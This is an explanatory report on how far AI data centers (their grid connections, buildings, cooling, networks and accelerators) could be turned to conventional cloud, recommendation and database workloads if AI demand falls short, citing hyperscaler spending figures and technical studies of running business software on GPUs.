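# The fungibility of AI data centers for ordinary cloud and product workloads

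## What an AI data center consists of and why its other uses matter

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. For most of the industry's history, those computers hosted websites, stored files and ran business software using central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips also found in laptops. An AI data center runs mainly on accelerators, chips suited to AI's arithmetic, which consists of enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions done at the same time. The most common accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called TPUs.

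AI data centers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, as happens each time a chatbot replies.

Hyperscalers, companies that run computing at very large scale across many data centers, own or use most of these sites. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google (whose parent company is Alphabet), Meta and Oracle. A single hyperscale site draws from 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt, according to *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026). A gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. The companies' spending on buildings, power equipment and servers is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets rather than on wages or electricity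 bills.

### What a purchase can reveal about its buyer

Spending on AI data centers is now so large that people, including economists, look to it for clues about the future. Wachter and Wachter (2026), for example, use investment figures as evidence about the course of AI in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*. A popular version of the argument is that nobody would spend this much without expecting transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

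That reasoning has a gap, because a company that buys an asset it could use in any future reveals little about which future it expects. Suppose a developer builds a plain warehouse in a town where a carmaker may open a plant. If any furniture shop or parcel company would rent the space, the warehouse tells the neighbors almost nothing about whether the developer expects the plant to open. A building with foundations for a stamping press would tell them much more. An AI data center could resemble either building, and some of its parts may be more specialized than others.

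Fungibility is the degree to which an asset bought for one use can serve another without large cost or loss of value. An AI data center's fallback use is the work it would do if the purpose it was built for did not materialize. Its fallback value is what it would earn in the best such use, compared with what it cost. A chip that does a job at five times the cost of a cheaper chip is technically reusable but has almost no commercial value for that job.

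Three fallback uses are large enough to matter:

- Conventional cloud is rented computing for websites, databases, storage and business software. It runs mostly on CPUs.
- Recommendations and advertising depend on recommender systems, software that predicts which posts, videos, products or ads a person will respond to and ranks them. Meta and Google earn most of their money this way.
- Existing demand for AI models covers the chatbots, coding tools and other AI services that people already pay for. These would need inference capacity even if models never improved again.

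Enterprises spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Synergy Research estimate reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). But that total includes both conventional cloud and the AI computing that the same companies rent out, and demand for the two is linked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that customers who invest in AI also buy more of Amazon's core cloud services. If he is right, a disappointment in AI would also reduce some conventional demand, just when the owners of idle accelerators were looking for it.

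### The scale of the spending

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, wrote one of the more careful accounts of the buildout, *Financing the AI Buildout*, for a Brookings conference in September 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together had about $97 billion in capital spending in 2020. Their total passed $400 billion in 2025 and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. That would be the first year in which their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations.

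The October 2026 earnings reports broadly fit his projection. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined third-quarter capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion, 84 percent above a year earlier. The four companies forecast a total of $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, a range also given in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Oracle is not included, and would have to add at least $60 billion to $80 billion for the five to pass $800 billion.

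Based on the companies' hints, Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will likely rise to a trillion dollars in 2027. In September, Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, forecast $1.8 trillion for the same four companies through 2028, which looks low if Fitzgerald is right.

Capex is an imperfect measure of a company's AI data centers because it includes spending that has little to do with AI and leaves out capacity that the company arranges for others to build. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but its cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of that. Meta owns only 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease them once they open in 2028 and 2029.

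Contracts for future years partly fill that gap. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg count, puts the five companies' commitments at more than $3 trillion, of which $1.3 trillion is future lease payments and $1.9 trillion is other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Some of the contracts run for decades, and some are unrelated to data centers (Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, and Meta's include consumer headsets), so the total is a better guide to the direction of AI spending than to its size.

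This spending has used up the spare cash that once let the companies easily absorb a failed investment. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capex, down 70 percent from a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, the figure was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A company that has run out of spare cash, or has signed a thirty-year lease, can't easily write off a mistake and needs the asset to earn something even if the original plan fails. The asset's value in other uses therefore matters to the company and to its lenders and landlords. The buyers also describe their spending as serving more than one purpose. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that the company expected to keep investing heavily to support both its core business and its newer AI projects, according to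 IT之家.

### What $8.2 billion buys

Van Nieuwerburgh analyzes an AI training campus that draws 200 megawatts. He assumes a power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its computers, of 1.2. This leaves about 167 megawatts for computing after cooling and electrical losses. One Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a cabinet ("rack") that holds 72 accelerators, draws about 142 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 kilowatts for a traditional rack of CPU servers. He therefore estimates that the campus could power about 1,170 of these Nvidia racks, or some 84,000 accelerators. Running continuously, it would use as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households.

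He puts the cost at roughly $8.2 billion, in three layers.

The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion. At $4 million each, the racks account for about $4.7 billion, leaving about $0.9 billion for the network that joins them, storage systems and other hardware. In a March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh used a different method to get $5.6 billion, pricing 70 percent of the campus's capacity at $40 million a megawatt, so the total is best treated as approximate.

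The facility costs $2.2 billion, or $11 million per megawatt, which covers the building and its cooling and electrical distribution systems. The remaining $0.4 billion pays for additional power infrastructure: substations, transmission line upgrades and the grid connection.

So about 68 percent of the money goes into computing equipment, 27 percent into the facility and 5 percent into power. Other figures are similar. In *Tracking Trillions* (2026), George Lee and Lucas Greenbaum of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute modeled $7.6 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2031, and their figures work out to 67 percent for computing, 28 percent for data centers and 5 percent for power. Alphabet's actual technical infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 was about 65 percent servers and networking and 35 percent data centers.

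Analysts agree less about the total cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, scaled up to a gigawatt, would cost $41 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), from Investing.com, reports an estimate of about $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and one of $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, which sells the chips and was probably anticipating more expensive ones. Bernstein's breakdown assigns the largest share of any to physical infrastructure, at $2.5 million of the $5.9 million per rack, or 42 percent. The other $3.4 million, or 58 percent, still goes to computing hardware.

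Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the physical facility made up a larger share of the cost in earlier generations of data centers. A company that overbuilds now is left mainly with accelerators, whereas in 2012 it would have been left mainly with real estate and ordinary servers. The case for easy reuse therefore has to hold for the chips, because they make up most of the cost.

### How long each layer lasts

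The layers also wear out at different speeds. Lee and Greenbaum give accelerators a useful life of four to six years, buildings about 20 years and power infrastructure 25 years or more. The companies' estimates are similar. Alphabet writes off its servers and networking gear over six years and its data centers over seven to 40 years. The data center range is presumably so wide because it covers both cooling pumps and concrete shells. Amazon, in its April 2026 letter to shareholders, gave 30 years or more for data centers and five to six for chips and servers.

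Take Van Nieuwerburgh's campus and write off each layer in equal yearly amounts, over six years for the equipment, 20 for the facility and 25 for the power infrastructure. These are the values that remain on the books:

| Layer | Cost when new | Left after 2 years | Left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $3.7 billion | nothing |
| Facility | $2.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
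| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Whole campus | $8.2 billion | $6.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The equipment is two-thirds of the purchase price but accounts for 88 percent of the yearly loss of value. Epoch AI, a research group that models the running cost of a one-gigawatt site, assumes an annual capital cost of 24 cents for every dollar of servers and networking and 13 cents for every dollar of facility. At those rates, which include the cost of capital, the equipment would make up about 80 percent of the campus's annual capital cost.

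Accounting lives are only conventions, though, and the economic life of an accelerator is disputed. Nvidia releases a new design every year, and each does much more work per dollar than the last. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 accelerator that its owner writes off at $10,000 a year for five years. If a newer chip makes it uneconomic to run after three, the books still show $20,000 of value that no customer will pay for. In Epoch AI's model, the whole site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

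However, owners can move older chips to less demanding work, such as some kinds of inference. Rental prices for Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are several generations old, were still high enough in early 2026 to suggest useful lives of five to six years or longer. Lee and Greenbaum caution that these prices may reflect either lasting usefulness or a shortage so severe that customers would rent anything. Fallback value matters if AI demand disappoints, and the shortage would then be over, so only lasting usefulness would help an owner.

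Lenders have begun to accept GPUs as collateral, much as they accept aircraft. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the analogy imperfect because AI hardware has a shorter economic life and its resale value depends on how model designs and demand for computing change. A substation carries far less of this risk.

The fungibility of an AI data center therefore depends on the component and the date, so a single answer would be misleading. Almost any large consumer of electricity might be able to use the grid connection, while the racks it feeds suit only a few kinds of software. If AI demand fell short in the campus's second year, its owner would have to find other work for $3.7 billion of accelerators, which would be most of the remaining value. In the seventh year, the original chips would be fully depreciated, and the owner could choose what kind of computer to install next with the existing building and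 power supply.

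## Reusing the building, the power and the location

The more closely the builder fitted the site to its first machines, the less free that choice would be. In *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that if AI moved to cooler or more efficient chips, today's campuses would become the equivalent of dead shopping malls, because nobody can rent a hall designed around one type of GPU to a logistics company. One of his readers offered a counterexample, a Chicago printing plant from about 1920. It stood next to a railway and had a heavy power supply and floors that could hold presses weighing hundreds of tons. Fiber-optic cables later followed the railway, the floors suited server racks and batteries, and the plant became one of the city's largest data centers.

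The reader and Friedman are mostly talking about different parts of a site. The reader is right about the land, the shell and the grid connection, but Friedman has the better case on the cooling and electrical equipment inside, which builders now design around particular racks.

### Land and the grid connection

Other users would want the grid connection more than any other part of an AI campus. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure, and that in many places electricity limits construction more than land or network links do. The next user of a working 200-megawatt connection would avoid that wait, so the connection could be worth more than the roughly $0.4 billion it cost. Another data center could take it over with almost no physical change. A factory could use it too, but would not qualify for the sales tax exemptions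 that many states and localities give on data center equipment.

A well-located data center with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, according to *AI Compute Financings*, an analysis of loans against AI chips by the credit rating agency KBRA. But power is scarce largely because of AI. If demand for AI fell, many owners would have spare grid connections at the same time, and the premium for them would shrink. Owners also can't move a substation, so a connection in a remote county is worth only what someone will pay to use electricity there.

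### The shell and its electrical system

The building shell needs little work to house ordinary servers. Microsoft's Fairwater sites, a series of very large AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia, have two-story GPU buildings because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them. This layout neither helps nor hurts ordinary servers.

The electrical system is more specialized. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says it is usually the most expensive part of a data center apart from the computers, with cooling second. A conversion that changes both systems therefore alters the most expensive parts of the facility itself.

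Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the GPUs at the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta have no on-site generators, no uninterruptible power supply (the batteries that carry a load through a short outage) and no second power feed. Microsoft chose a location with a very reliable grid instead, and says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability (about 53 minutes of outage a year) for the price of 99.9 percent (almost nine hours).

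A training run can restart from its last saved copy after an outage, but an outage is more disruptive to a payments database. To host conventional cloud workloads in a training hall without backup power, an owner would have to add batteries, generators and a second power feed, or run each application at more than one site. The cost would depend on the size of the conventional load, which could be small.

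### Why ordinary racks leave power unused

Rack density is the electrical power, in kilowatts, that one cabinet of servers draws. Conventional servers have a lower rack density than AI servers, so a building full of them could leave most of an AI campus's power idle.

Suppose the owner of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus replaced each of its roughly 1,170 racks, which draw 142 kilowatts each, with a conventional 10-kilowatt rack. The new racks would draw 11.7 megawatts, which is 7 percent of the 166.7 megawatts available for computing. Using all of that power would take about 16,670 conventional racks, 14 times the number of rack positions.

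The owner would have paid for the other 155 megawatts of capacity and have no way to use it. A new facility for such a small load would cost about $150 million at Van Nieuwerburgh's rate of $11 million per megawatt, but this owner would have spent $2.2 billion on the building and more on the grid connection.

That is an upper bound on the waste, because it assumes that the owner adds no floor space. Microsoft already puts general-purpose buildings on its AI campuses. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that each Fairwater pairs a GPU building of about 300 megawatts with a standard 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes the smaller building as air-cooled and says that its machines process data for AI training. An owner could add conventional capacity by putting up more such buildings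 on the same grid connection, if the land allowed. That would use the spare power, but the owner would have to pay for the new buildings and still have a half-empty GPU hall.

CPU racks also draw more power than they used to. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors give 15 to 20 kilowatts as typical for a modern cloud data center, but the densest racks draw far more. heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* describes water-cooled Supermicro servers that fit 160 conventional processors into a rack, and puts the draw of the processors alone at 75 kilowatts. Nvidia sells a rack of 256 of its own Vera CPUs, which operators can set to draw between 250 and 450 watts each, for a total of 64 to 115 kilowatts before memory, networking and other parts.

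The table shows how much of the campus's power each type would use if it filled the same 1,170 positions.

| Type of rack | Power per rack | Total | Share of 166.7 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional CPU rack | 10 kW | 11.7 MW | 7% |
| Typical modern cloud rack | 15–20 kW | 18–23 MW | 11–14% |
| Water-cooled conventional CPUs (chips only) | 75 kW | 88 MW | 53% |
| Nvidia Vera CPUs (chips only) | 64–115 kW | 75–135 MW | 45–81% |
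| Nvidia GB300 accelerators | 142 kW | 166 MW | 100% |

The stranded share could range from nine-tenths down to a fifth or less, depending on what the owner buys. The dense racks fit the campus better, but filling it with Vera racks would take about 300,000 processors, and the owner would have to buy them all and find customers. Nvidia markets these racks mainly for running the code that AI agents write, so their sales are weak evidence of demand for conventional cloud. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU in Detail* considers the chip too specialized to be a true general-purpose CPU like Intel's and AMD's. Vera also uses a different instruction set from those CPUs, so customers would have to adapt some of their software.

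### Cooling for a different kind of server

An air-cooled server draws in cool air, blows it over the metal fins on its chips and pushes the hot air out into the room. Large fan units cool that air by passing it over coils that carry cold water, and a chiller, essentially an industrial refrigerator, cools the water. The American standards body ASHRAE recommends that air enter servers at 18 to 27°C. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips.

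Whether a liquid-cooled hall can hold air-cooled servers depends on the generation of AI rack it was built for. The GB300 racks in Van Nieuwerburgh's example still need some air cooling. Lenovo says its version draws 135 kilowatts and gives off about 10 percent of its heat to the air, so a hall built for these racks must remove roughly 13.5 kilowatts of heat from the air at each rack position. That is enough to cool a traditional 10-kilowatt server rack but not a modern one, which draws 15 to 20 kilowatts.

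Some of that cooling may be attached to the racks, however. ServeTheHome describes a Supermicro system in which a radiator on the back door of each GB300 rack cools the hot air before it reaches the room. If the operator removed the old racks with their doors, the new racks would need their own radiator doors.

Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is harder to replace with air-cooled servers. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes systems with no fans, in which coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. In many climates, outdoor radiators can remove that heat without a chiller for nearly the whole year. The air in the room can be as warm as a summer day because the servers don't depend on it for cooling.

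This saves energy and water, but 45°C coolant can't cool air to 27°C. To install air-cooled servers in a hall built this way, an owner would need chillers, cold-water pipes and fan units. A large fan unit, called a fan wall, can remove 500 to 600 kilowatts of heat. The 11.7 megawatts of ordinary racks in the density example would need 20 to 24 fan walls, and a full 166.7 megawatts of air-cooled equipment would need roughly 280 to 330, not counting spares. Fan walls also need a corridor behind them and a path through the ceiling for the hot air, which a hall designed for liquid cooling may not have. Radiator doors avoid much of this construction and can cool racks of 30 to 40 kilowatts, but they cost more and still need cold water.

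Converting a Rubin hall to liquid-cooled CPUs would probably take much less work than converting it to air-cooled servers. Nvidia offers a common rack design that accepts GPUs, its own CPUs and conventional x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. The Vera CPU rack uses that design and is entirely liquid-cooled.

Owners who convert older data centers to AI have the opposite problem. Their halls have plenty of cool air but too little power in any one place. Replacing a 15- or 20-kilowatt rack with a 142-kilowatt one means delivering seven to nine times as much electricity to the same position and laying pipes for coolant. Van Nieuwerburgh says many existing facilities can't do this without extensive retrofits.

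In February 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues predicted that a shortage of buildings ready for liquid cooling would lead companies to use inefficient stopgaps. Radiator doors were already one way to cool denser racks, and xAI combined them with direct liquid cooling at its large cluster in Memphis.

Converting an AI hall to ordinary servers is physically easier than the reverse, because an owner can leave power unused, but it is also less rewarding. An owner would sensibly pay no more for either conversion than a new facility would cost, unless the site's grid connection would take years to replace.

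### The network and the distance to users

An AI data center has one network that connects its accelerators to each other and another that connects the site to the outside world. The internal network at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has about five million connections, and its links between GPUs carry 800 gigabits per second so that hundreds of thousands of chips can work on one training job. Websites and business software rarely need a network this large or fast. Microsoft built it with Ethernet, the standard technology for office and cloud networks, so it could probably reuse some of the switches elsewhere. Much of the remaining equipment would have no use once the accelerators were removed.

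The external network is easier to reuse. Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in a year to connect its AI sites, and fiber can carry any kind of data. But distance still adds delay. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so every 1,000 kilometers between two computers adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip.

An extra 10 milliseconds of network delay makes little difference to a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. It matters much more to a business application that queries its database 50 times in a row, because the delays add up to half a second. An owner can avoid this by putting the application and the database on the same site. But a customer whose data is already in a cloud region near a large city has little reason to move it to a distant campus.

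Analysts disagree about how much AI computing has to be near its users. Van Nieuwerburgh says that companies can train models far from users, but that inference for products such as AI agents, recommendation engines and weather apps often needs to be close to population centers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that today's largest uses of inference, ChatGPT and coding agents, are not sensitive to delay and will become even less so as AI systems take on longer tasks. They seem right about agents, since a few milliseconds of network delay make no practical difference to a research task that takes several minutes. Van Nieuwerburgh's point holds better for a social media feed, which has to choose its next posts while the user is scrolling.

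Data residency rules, and contracts that reflect them, can rule out a site even when delay doesn't matter, because they require some information to stay within a country or region. Microsoft created its EU Data Boundary for European customers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that he can't simply send their requests to Texas and back, even when nobody is waiting for an immediate answer.

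A remote campus is therefore well suited to training, generating training data and running agents that work for minutes or hours. It could also take conventional jobs such as backups and overnight data analysis, but it is a poor place for a European bank's customer records. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors expect much of the future growth in AI to come from large companies with strict rules about where their data can go. If so, even a site that keeps its accelerators could be in the wrong place for some of the customers it would turn to if it lost its original ones.

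### Microsoft's flexible fleet

Nadella set out his approach to these problems in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He wanted what he called a fungible fleet of data centers that could train models, generate data and serve many different models to customers around the world.

He worried about getting stuck with a single generation of chips. He expected Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin Ultra racks to need very different power and cooling from the racks he was installing, so he preferred to add capacity every year rather than build several gigawatts to one specification and spend four or five years depreciating them.

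He also feared building a network around one kind of model. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model run for each piece of text, and this changes how the chips need to exchange data. He said another such breakthrough could make a company's whole network layout useless. If he is right, moving a site from one generation of AI to the next can be expensive too, even when demand for AI stays strong.

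Nadella uses "fungible" in a narrow sense. In a LinkedIn post quoted in W.Media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta*, he said that Fairwater reflected a vision of infrastructure for "any workload, anywhere". But the workloads Microsoft lists for the site are all forms of AI, including pre-training, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. The company calls Fairwater a departure from the traditional cloud data center. Its flexibility is good evidence that an owner can move a site between AI jobs, but does little to show that the same site could host ordinary business software at a reasonable cost.

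Nadella also sells Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so he has an interest in presenting a varied fleet as wise. He told Patel that much of Azure's profit on AI work would come from the storage, databases and other services that customers buy along with accelerators.

From the second half of 2024, Microsoft slowed its own construction and gave up sites that it had planned to lease. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that would have opened by 2028. The sites it gave up were in Phoenix, Chicago, Britain, the Nordic countries and elsewhere. They went to rivals including Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out accelerators).

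Nadella's explanation is that he wanted different locations, a steadier pace and less dependence on one customer, OpenAI. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors agree that Microsoft partly chose to step back, but they also blame slow construction and a failure to see how much demand was coming. They estimate that Oracle's contracts with OpenAI, some of which Microsoft might have had, will bring in about $150 billion of gross profit. Microsoft was soon renting capacity from neoclouds to make up the shortage. (The two accounts are not fully independent, because Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis helped to conduct the interview and is a co-author of the analysis.)

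Whatever the motive, the episode shows that planned data centers can change hands quickly and that a site one hyperscaler rejects can suit another. It is weaker evidence that sites would find new users if demand for AI fell. Microsoft was mostly abandoning non-binding letters of intent, so no one had to strip out a finished hall. The companies that took the sites also wanted them for AI, during a boom in which almost any site with a large power supply could attract a tenant.

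### Building first and choosing the servers later

Meta has tried to stay flexible by committing to buildings before it commits to servers. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, Susan Li said Meta wants as much computing capacity as it can get for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and beyond, it is building data centers and network foundations now and will choose the servers when it has a better idea of how many it needs. Li said that because these assets last so long, Meta can adjust its investment to the pace of AI adoption.

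A company that builds the facility and power infrastructure first can postpone its decision on the computing equipment, which is about two-thirds of the cost. If demand for AI fell short, it could leave some halls empty or fill them with cheaper machines. If demand grew, it would already have the power that its competitors were waiting for. Friedman similarly recommends building the substations first, adding floor space in 50-megawatt blocks as demand appears, and using cooling equipment that the owner can remove and install elsewhere.

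The flexibility costs money, because an empty building earns nothing while its owner pays for the capital. It is also technically limited, because the builder has to decide how much power each row will carry, how warm the coolant will be and whether to install chillers long before the servers arrive. A hall that can take air-cooled servers, today's AI racks and whatever Nvidia sells in 2028 needs equipment that would be partly unused with any one of them. Designing for a single type of rack avoids that expense but settles much of the choice of servers in advance.

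## Running conventional cloud software on AI hardware

The simplest fallback for an owner who has already filled a hall with AI racks would be to leave them in place and run ordinary cloud software on them. Most of that software would run badly on accelerators or not at all, because programmers wrote it for CPUs, which work very differently.

### Why most software stays on CPUs

A server CPU has between a few dozen and a few hundred cores, and each core can run a different program. A GPU has thousands of smaller arithmetic units that work in groups. Nvidia's chips run threads (streams of work) in groups of 32 called "warps", and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time. This suits multiplying large matrices, where every thread performs the same operations on different numbers.

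Business software is full of branches. Suppose an online shop's checkout code has one path for members and another for guests. If a warp has threads serving both kinds of customer, the GPU runs the two paths one after the other, and the threads that need the other path sit idle. If each of the warp's 32 threads took a different path, 31 would be idle at any moment.

*VectorVisor* (Ginzburg, Shahrad and Freedman, 2023) describes several other obstacles. Neighboring GPU threads need to read neighboring data, because scattered reads can cut memory bandwidth by a factor of up to 32. A GPU program normally runs to the end without a pause, whereas a CPU constantly switches between tasks. GPU code also can't make system calls, which programs use to open files or send messages through the operating system. Operating systems run on the CPU and treat the GPU as an attached device, as does the virtual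 machine software that cloud companies use to divide one server among many customers.

Memory is another limit. The largest GPUs have 288 gigabytes, while a CPU server has several terabytes, according to *Rethinking Analytical Processing in the GPU Era* (Yogatama, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

VectorVisor is a translator that Ginzburg and colleagues built to get around some of these obstacles. It runs thousands of copies of an unmodified program on a GPU at once, each with different input. Compared with Intel servers on Amazon's cloud, it did up to 2.9 times as much work per dollar. It did better on four benchmarks, including password hashing, image blurring and producing PDF bills, but worse on file compression and text processing. The copies worked best with only 3 to 4 megabytes of memory each, and a batch took 84 to 1,040 times as long as on a CPU. That delay might be acceptable for an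 overnight job, but it is too long for loading a web page.

### One web request, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens a page that shows an old order. The table follows the request through a CPU server.

| Step | What the CPU server does | What a GPU could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Receives the data from the network and decrypts it | Some decryption, in large batches |
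| Routing | Reads the address, checks the login and picks the code to run | Almost nothing |
| Lookup | Searches a cache in memory, then the database, for one order | Lookups, if thousands arrive together |
| Page | Puts the order into a template | Little, unless many customers want the same kind of page |
| Reply | Compresses and encrypts the page, writes a log entry and sends it | Some compression and encryption, in large batches |

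The lookup is a few memory reads, each of which depends on the one before, so it leaves thousands of arithmetic units almost entirely idle. (If the page also showed recommended products, a GPU could rank them.) Much of the remaining work is supporting tasks such as handling network traffic, logging and compression. *Accelerometer* (Sriraman and Dhanotia, 2020) found that some of Facebook's services spent as little as 18 percent of their CPU cycles on their core task and the rest on supporting tasks like these.

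Researchers have moved parts of this sequence to GPUs by processing similar requests in batches. *MemcachedGPU* does this for Memcached, a widely used cache, and *Rhythm* does it for a simulated banking website. *High-Throughput Transaction Executions on Graphics Processors* (2011) explains that databases need batches because a GPU that handles one transaction at a time leaves most of its hardware unused. The more recent systems compared in *GPU-Accelerated OLTP* (2024) still process transactions in batches. A busy website might get enough requests to fill a batch quickly, but a small company's database would not.

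Batching also makes customers wait. *SIMR*, by Khairy, Alawneh and colleagues, cites earlier experiments in which GPUs took 10 times as long as CPUs to respond to Memcached requests and 6,000 times as long on a web benchmark. Those experiments used much older GPUs, and *SIMR* proposes a rival kind of chip.

Their own measurements suggest that branching may be the smaller problem. When they grouped requests to the same small service 32 at a time, in order of arrival, 68 percent of the thread capacity did useful work, and smarter grouping raised this to 92 percent. Even perfect grouping would not remove the delay or the GPU's dependence on a CPU for network and storage access.

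### Database analytics

The software that does move to GPUs applies the same operation to a large amount of data. Database analytics is the best example. A query for total sales by region over five years reads millions or billions of rows and processes them all the same way, and GPUs can read their own memory much faster than CPUs can read theirs.

In *Accelerating Presto with GPUs*, Bauer, Garcés-Erice and colleagues (2026) adapted Presto, an open-source program for running SQL database queries, to run on GPUs. On Amazon's cloud, they compared eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs with CPU clusters of various sizes, using 22 business queries modeled on a common benchmark. Measured by the cost of a run multiplied by the time it took, the GPUs were 2.3 times better than the best CPU cluster on one terabyte of data and 6.3 times better on three terabytes.

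Those figures overstate the saving because cost already depends on time, so the measure counts speed twice. If the GPU and CPU clusters had the same hourly price, GPUs running 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast would produce those scores, but would reduce cost only by the same factors of 1.5 and 2.5.

The RTX PRO is also a cheaper card than the accelerators in a training cluster. Bauer and colleagues did run the one-terabyte queries on eight B200s, which Nvidia sells for training. The queries took 19.9 seconds, compared with 93 seconds on eight older A100s. They give no cost for either.

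The gain depends on keeping the data in GPU memory. When the A100s had to exchange intermediate results through the CPUs, the 22 queries took 828 seconds instead of 93. Queries failed if they needed more memory than the GPUs had, although the developers are working on a way to move the excess to CPU memory.

Yogatama and colleagues report a larger gain for their system, Sirius, which ran queries seven times as fast as the CPU database DuckDB at the same rental cost, also with data that fit in memory. But they compare a GPU rented from Lambda Labs, a neocloud, at $3.20 an hour with a CPU machine rented from Amazon at $7.34, so part of the advantage may reflect the two providers' different pricing. Prices within a single cloud favor the GPU less. *GPU Acceleration of SQL Analytics on Compressed Data* (2025) gives Azure prices of $3.67 an hour for a machine with one A100 and $3.07 for a 64-processor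 CPU machine. At those prices, the GPU machine has to be about 20 percent faster to break even.

The commercial record is mixed. In the closest test, Voltron Data's GPU query system beat Photon, a leading CPU-based engine, by only 12.3 percent after adjusting for cost, according to *Theseus* (2025). Voltron Data has since closed. But Bauer and colleagues, of IBM and Nvidia, say their system has begun to run customers' production workloads.

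A slump in AI would push the price of GPU analytics below the prices assumed in any of these papers, because owners of idle GPUs could rent them out for anything above the cost of running them. More customers would then have a reason to switch.

### Vector search and data preparation

Vector search finds the texts or images most similar to a given one. Software turns each item into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses an index to look for the nearest vectors. *PilotANN* (2025) describes a system that splits each search between a GPU and a CPU. Its GPU machine cost $2.81 an hour and the CPU-only machine $1.69, yet the GPU machine handled 2.3 to 3.2 times as many searches per dollar, so it was roughly four to five times as fast. A rival index that ran entirely on the GPU performed worse than the CPU once the data no longer fit in the GPU's memory.

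Mageirakos, André and colleagues (2026), in *To GPU or Not to GPU*, found a similar limit when they combined vector search with SQL queries. With a standard index, the GPU was worth using for the search only if the index was already in GPU memory, even when a very fast link connected the CPU and GPU. Separating the small index from the much larger vectors restored the GPU's advantage because less data had to move.

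Preparing data for these systems benefits less from GPUs. In *The Clustering Strikes Back* (2026), a GPU machine built a vector index faster than a CPU machine did, but the total cost was about the same because the GPU machine was more expensive to rent. File formats can also slow the work. Bauer and colleagues found that an early version of their software read Parquet, a format already used to store vast amounts of business data, at a tenth of the speed their storage allowed.

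### Video, graphics and scientific computing

Video processing benefits from a dedicated encoding circuit, which some GPUs lack. Nvidia's *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) compares two of the company's GPUs at converting video clips to a standard format. The L40S has circuits for both decoding and encoding. The H100, a more expensive training chip, has circuits only for decoding, so 28 CPU cores did the encoding. With similar software, the L40S was 17 percent faster. After Nvidia grouped the clips and changed the software, the L40S was more than six times as fast as the H100 setup.

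The encoding circuits also save electricity. In *Evaluation of NVENC Split-Frame Encoding (SFE) for UHD Video Transcoding* (2025), a GPU drew 38 to 48 watts while encoding, compared with 150 watts for a desktop CPU doing the same job in software. An owner of H100s would not get this saving.

Training chips such as Nvidia's H100 GPU are also poorly suited to graphics, because Nvidia leaves out most of the hardware for drawing images. It sells other cards, including the L40S, for rendering.

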